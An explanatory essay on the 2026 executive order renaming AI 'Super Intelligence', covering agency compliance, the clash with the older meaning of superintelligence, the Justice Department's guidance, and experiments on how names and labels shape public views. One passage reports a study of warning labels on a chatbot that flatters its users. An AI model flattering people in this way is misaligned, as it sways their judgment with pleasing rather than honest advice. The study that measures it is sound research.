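*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces Trump's objection to the word "artificial" to July 2025, when he told an audience that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". That December he suggested "supreme intelligence". In September 2026 he asked followers on his social network to choose between superior, extreme and supreme intelligence. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that American documents would from then on refer to "super intelligence", which had not been one of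 the three options.

A week later, he signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

The executive order gives "Super Intelligence" the same definition that "artificial intelligence" has in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order therefore changes terminology and not the range of technologies that federal law covers. Statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording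 unless someone amends them. Because the name changed and the definition did not, the order comes fairly close to a controlled test of the name's effects.

The definition is broad enough that federal officials should now use "Super Intelligence" for a spam filter, because it predicts which messages are unwanted, and for a hiring tool, because it recommends whom to interview.

### How far agencies complied

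The State Department was the first to act. Within hours of the UN speech, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary, told the bureau that deals with international organisations to replace every reference to "Artificial Intelligence" in its "documents and positions", according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026). American representatives used the new term at a Security Council meeting on AI the next day. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that a cable in October extended the rule to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records.

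Compliance is widespread but inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that describes a supply-chain agreement as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance Super Intelligence, but half of the twelve projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Most of this inconsistency is probably inertia, since scientists named their projects before the order and nobody has much reason to change the names.

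Outside the federal government, responses mostly split along political lines. Elon Musk promised to rename his company SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on an earnings call. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 30 September requiring state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever "rebranded or different terminology" Washington adopts.

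Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis for privacy professionals, expects companies to meet "SI" in federal material while state laws, contracts and supplier questionnaires go on using "AI". The two terms may refer to the same system in one document but not in another. A firm that supplies the same chatbot to a federal agency and a Californian one will call it "SI" in one contract and "AI" in the other, and each contract will need a definition showing that the terms mean the same thing.

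The renaming also makes government records harder to search. A historian who counts federal reports that use the term "artificial intelligence" will find a steep fall after September 2026, even if agencies write as many reports on the subject as before.

### Whether the new name is more accurate

The administration says the new term is more accurate. According to the order, today's leading systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence, and the new term "more appropriately captures" their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. Trump repeated in December that it was "a much more accurate term", though he added that the technology might sometimes be "too super". The complaint about the old term has some merit, since "artificial" can suggest an imitation as well as something made by people. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a summer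 research project. Guy Zidkia, the head of an AI company, told Giella that the new term reflects where the technology is already heading.

Critics object that "superintelligence" already had a meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made it the usual name for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Walker (2026) pointed this out in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* on the day of the speech, and found it unclear whether Trump meant to invoke the existing idea. The order's definition makes the problem worse. The abilities of the best systems could justify calling those systems super, but the order applies the word to every program that makes a prediction.

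The conflict between the two meanings matters because people are trying to regulate superintelligence in the older sense. In October 2025 thousands of people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a call to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban in the week of the Justice Department's guidance. Someone who knows only the federal usage would think his ban covered even ordinary software such as spam filters. A specialist would take Trump's promise at the UN to "encourage super intelligence" as a plan to build machines that outperform people at everything, while a federal official would take it as general support for the software industry.

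Legislators can avoid the confusion by defining their terms, as drafters did with "deepfake", so a ban would survive in court, but it would be harder to explain to the public. An opponent could quote the federal definition against the bill, and a pollster who asks whether the government should ban "super intelligence" will get answers based on two different meanings. Nobody has yet measured how often people confuse the two.

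The administration may not have intended this confusion. Walker notes that the rebranding came amid protests over data centres and fears about jobs, and that Trump compared warnings about AI to a "hoax", which points to an attempt to improve the technology's image. Hendrix connects the rebranding with Trump's wish to present the United States as dominant. Either motive would be enough to explain it, and confusing regulators would have been a roundabout way to stop bills that the president's allies in Congress could block directly.

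The order binds only the executive branch, so Congress does not have to follow it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed that from next year, when his party takes control, Congress would use "SI" only for models close to or above "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu thus objects only to the order's use of the term for less capable AI.

### The Justice Department's guidance

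The most concrete document to use the new name so far concerns corporate crime. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department set up a task force in November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. On 3 December the department announced guidance, drawn up with this Super Intelligence Task Force, on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI" (Department of Justice, 2026).

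Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that under the nine-page memo, firms should be ready to show prosecutors which tools they use to track risks, what their AI has permission to do, and how managers learn of incidents. Telling a system to "follow the law" is not enough. Prosecutors may credit a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent a crime, and unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable.

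But the rule did not change. The memo's cover page states that it "creates no new legal obligations", and the department promises to treat AI like any other product under existing law. The department had already added questions about AI to its general guidance on compliance programmes in September 2024, under President Biden. That guidance asked whether companies had assessed the technology's risks and checked that it worked as intended. The new memo focuses much more on systems that act with some independence. That reflects what companies have started to use since 2024, and prosecutors would have needed the same advice even if the task force had kept "AI" in its title.

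The name could still affect who reads the memo. Suppose a regional bank scores loan applications with a ten-year-old program, which counts as Super Intelligence under the order because it makes predictions. The bank's compliance officer could reasonably assume that guidance on "Super Intelligence" is about the latest chatbots and put it aside. Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) explained the term as the department's word for "advanced AI", which would leave out the bank's program. Smalley, quoting the memo, had to insert "artificial intelligence" in brackets after "SI". If the program later contributed to a crime, the bank would face the same law, but it would have missed advice on how to earn credit from prosecutors.

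The government bodies are also easy to confuse. In October, Trump had announced a White House "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Giella mistakenly credits this group with the guidance, which came from the Justice Department's separate task force.

### What a new definition could change

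One part of the order could change more than wording. It gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to the existing definition of AI. Wiley expects any such changes to affect the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards and federal research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

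A definition that repeated section 9401(3) would not change what those laws cover. One that required abilities near or beyond the human level would fit the term "super intelligence" better and would meet Lieu's objection. But if it replaced the current definition everywhere, those laws would stop covering ordinary programs such as the bank's, and NIST could lose its mandate to write standards for them. Drafters could prevent this by keeping "artificial intelligence" in the statutes and adding "super intelligence" as a narrower category, which is how most specialists already use the two terms.

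## Experiments that change only the wording

When President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence", he changed the name but kept the definition. The new name's effect is still hard to measure, because every agency got the order at once and much else in American politics changed in the same months. Experiments avoid this problem by using one name with some people and another with others at the same time.

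### How such an experiment works

Suppose researchers write a paragraph about the man who faked a nude of his former colleague, and randomly assign each of 400 volunteers to read one of two versions. One says he made a "deepfake" and the other says he made a "digital forgery", but every other word is the same. The volunteers then rate from 1 to 7 how severely a court should punish him. Random assignment matters because people who already say "digital forgery" probably care more about the issue than people who say "deepfake". It spreads such people evenly across the two groups, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the word.

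Researchers usually report the gap as an effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If the averages are 5.0 and 4.7 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the effect size is 0.2, which is small. A random person from the first group would give a harsher rating than a random person from the second about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the word had no effect. With thousands of participants, researchers can be nearly certain that such an effect exists, even if it is too small to change many verdicts or votes.

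### "Algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested the terms that researchers and officials use for software that makes decisions about people. In the first experiment, 397 people, mostly British, each rated one of ten terms. On five-point scales, participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than "computer program" (2.39 against 1.76) and more capable than "sophisticated statistical model" (4.01 against 3.44). But the term made no significant difference when participants judged whether the software would do better than a person at 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness or predicting the weather. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a person led participants to lump all the terms together as "not a human".

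In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, software evaluates his performance from recordings of his customer calls. In the other, it assigns him a piece of factory machinery to check. Each participant read one version, which used one of six terms for the software or replaced it with a human manager. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

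| Who or what decides | Fairness, evaluating Chris | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, evaluating Chris | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 5.62 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 5.91 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 5.67 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 5.89 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 5.73 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 5.56 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
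| Human manager | 5.80 | 5.96 | 4.61 | 5.38 |

Participants rated it about a point fairer for a "sophisticated statistical model" to evaluate Chris than for "artificial intelligence", a difference of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. But when the software assigned work, "sophisticated statistical model" had the lowest ratings of all the terms, so no term always gets the best ratings. The task mattered more than the term, since the fairness rating for "artificial intelligence" was 3.00 when it evaluated Chris and 5.62 when it assigned work.

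Each group had only 40 to 48 people, so the smaller gaps, including the one between "artificial intelligence" and "computer program", may be due to chance. The term had no significant effect on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just.

Langer and colleagues suspect that words matter most where people are already uneasy about using software, because uneasy people look harder for clues about it. They also expect the effect to shrink when people know how a system works, though they did not test this. If they are right, the choice of word could matter in the notices that Colorado's 2026 Act requires before software helps make a decision about someone. An employer would have a reason to write "statistical model" instead of "AI" unless the rules specify the wording.

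### What people call a "deepfake"

Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* describes a 2023 experiment by Ziv Epstein and three colleagues with more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. The researchers gave each person one of nine terms at random and descriptions of 20 types of content, then asked whether the term applied to each type. People associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" most closely with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. They did not associate "edited", "synthetic" or "not real" closely with either kind.

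This is the best evidence that the word "deepfake" itself makes people think of deception, as the realism tests in several American laws suggest. It doesn't show that the word led legislators to adopt those tests, because the same news coverage of election fakes could have influenced both them and the public.

Participants did not treat AI as essential to a deepfake, so someone who made a fake in Photoshop would gain little if a judge fell back on the word's ordinary meaning, as Mohlin worries might happen.

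Translation can also change what a term means. Chinese speakers associated the word for "artificial" with human involvement, while speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese associated it with automation. A label that works in one country may therefore not work in another.

### Labels attached to content

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) later tested such terms on actual posts. Each of 3,223 Americans saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had no label and the rest had one of four. "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. The result for "manipulated" fits the 2023 finding that people take the word as a warning. People also drew conclusions about truth from "AI-generated", which only describes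 how an image was made.

The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. The other three labels reduced sharing and liking. In a second experiment with 4,356 people, "AI-generated" again had no significant effect on sharing. A label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

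These labels differed in more than name. The "false" label, for example, mentioned a review by independent fact-checkers, which is extra information and a good reason to doubt a post. Wittenberg and colleagues also used only misleading images, so they could not show how labels affect responses to harmless ones.

Altay and colleagues tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, who rated those labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate even when they were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study with more than 1,300 American and European participants, reports that when some images carried AI labels, people were more inclined to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures.

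Altay and colleagues then told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. According to The Decoder, people distrusted the headlines only if they got no definition or were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The distrust disappeared when the definition limited AI to improving style and clarity. So a definition can override a name for ordinary readers as well as in court, at least when they read it just before answering.

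Labels seem to change what people think of a source more than how much it influences them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that British readers thought a policy article with an AI label was less accurate, but the label did not significantly change their support for the policy.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a similar result for a chatbot that flatters its users. The researchers assigned 2,610 people to see either no label or one of three increasingly severe ones. A notice that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. Warnings about its flattery, or about the effects of that flattery, lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people.

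A label's visibility may matter more than its wording. In tests by The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, but full-screen labels did.

### Support for bans and regulation

The most direct test of a contested name for a harm is *Deepfakes by another name … are still dangerous* (Yang, 2026). In it, 401 people with an average age of under 21, about half of them business students, answered the same questions about either "deepfakes" or "synthetic avatars". On a five-point scale, the average perceived risk was 3.83 for "deepfakes" and 3.35 for "synthetic avatars", a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. People who read "deepfakes" also agreed more strongly that the technology should be banned.

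The name did not significantly change the overall scores for benefits or for acceptable uses. Those scores averaged only about 1.5 and 1.6 out of 5, so "deepfake" had little room to lower them further. The two names also may not refer to the same thing. An "avatar" can be a digital figure that someone makes of themselves, so some participants may have been judging a less harmful product. Comparing "deepfake" with "digital forgery" would be fairer, since both imply an unwelcome fake, and would probably show a smaller gap.

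Broader questions about regulation have produced null results. In an earlier survey of 2,000 Americans by GovAI, an AI policy research centre, similar shares agreed that the technology needs careful management whether the question mentioned "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". About four in five agreed, which left little room for wording to raise support. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% with no argument, 61% after an argument in favour and 60% after arguments on both sides.

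Words can still affect feelings without affecting policy views. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, an early experiment with 552 participants, reports that the terms used for AI influenced how anxious people felt about it.

New information can change policy views too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans. The study tested messages, so it can't support a claim about the effect of names.

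### Names that nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment appears to compare "revenge porn" with "image-based sexual abuse" or "non-consensual intimate imagery" while keeping the facts the same. This gap is serious because campaigners' case against the old name depends partly on a prediction about behaviour. Yiota Souras, a lawyer at NCMEC, told The 19th that calling any sexually explicit image pornographic affects how police, juries and doctors view the crimes. That is plausible, but the word "revenge" also gives the offender a spiteful motive, and some jurors might punish him more harshly for it.

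Eaton et al. (2025) showed 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia digitally generated nudes and asked how much they blamed the victim and the perpetrator. The researchers varied the victim's race and gender. Others could easily test the effect of wording by keeping the victim the same and varying the name of the offence.

No experiment appears to compare "hallucination" with "error" or "confabulation" either. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that misleading terms make people more likely to misunderstand the technology, but doesn't test this.

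The closest evidence comes from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), in which 470 people watched either one of three short videos about language models or no video. Presenting the models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. But a video contains much more than one word, and believing that a chatbot has a mind is different from having a view about who is responsible for its mistakes. A better test would show everyone the same invented medical citation, call it a "hallucination" for some and an "error" for others, and ask how responsible the company is.

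### Juries, voters and drafting committees

Most of these experiments measured what people said a few minutes after seeing a word once. Wittenberg and colleagues gave participants an unrelated task before asking what they believed, and the labels still had an effect, but nobody checked again a month later. A label's effect may also weaken as people see it more often.

Years of use could make a name's effect stronger or weaker than an experiment suggests. People who read "deepfake" in Yang's study had probably seen the word in many news stories about abuse, while few had seen "synthetic avatar". If newspapers used the new name for the same abuse, it would probably take on the same associations, and the gap would shrink.

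The results are most likely to carry over to voters answering a poll or reading a short ballot question, because they also respond quickly to a few words. A proposal to ban "deepfakes" would probably get more support than one to ban "synthetic avatars". In a long campaign, though, opponents would have time to explain what the proposal covered.

Jurors, like survey participants, are ordinary people who judge one case, but they hear evidence for days and the judge defines the offence for them. The experiment on definitions suggests that the judge's definition would weaken the effect of a name, though probably less where the law leaves more to jurors' judgment, such as how much money a victim should receive. Jurors also hear the lawyers' chosen words well before the judge's definition, and the headline experiment did not test that order.

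Drafting committees are least like survey participants, since their members work on a text for months with legal advice and pressure from lobbyists. A loaded word probably does little to change how severe they think a harm is. But the 2023 finding about which examples a word brings to mind may still apply to them. A committee writing a bill on "deepfakes" may start from examples of people being fooled. Researchers could check this by asking legislative staff or law students to draft a definition under one of two names, then counting how many drafts in each group include a realism test.
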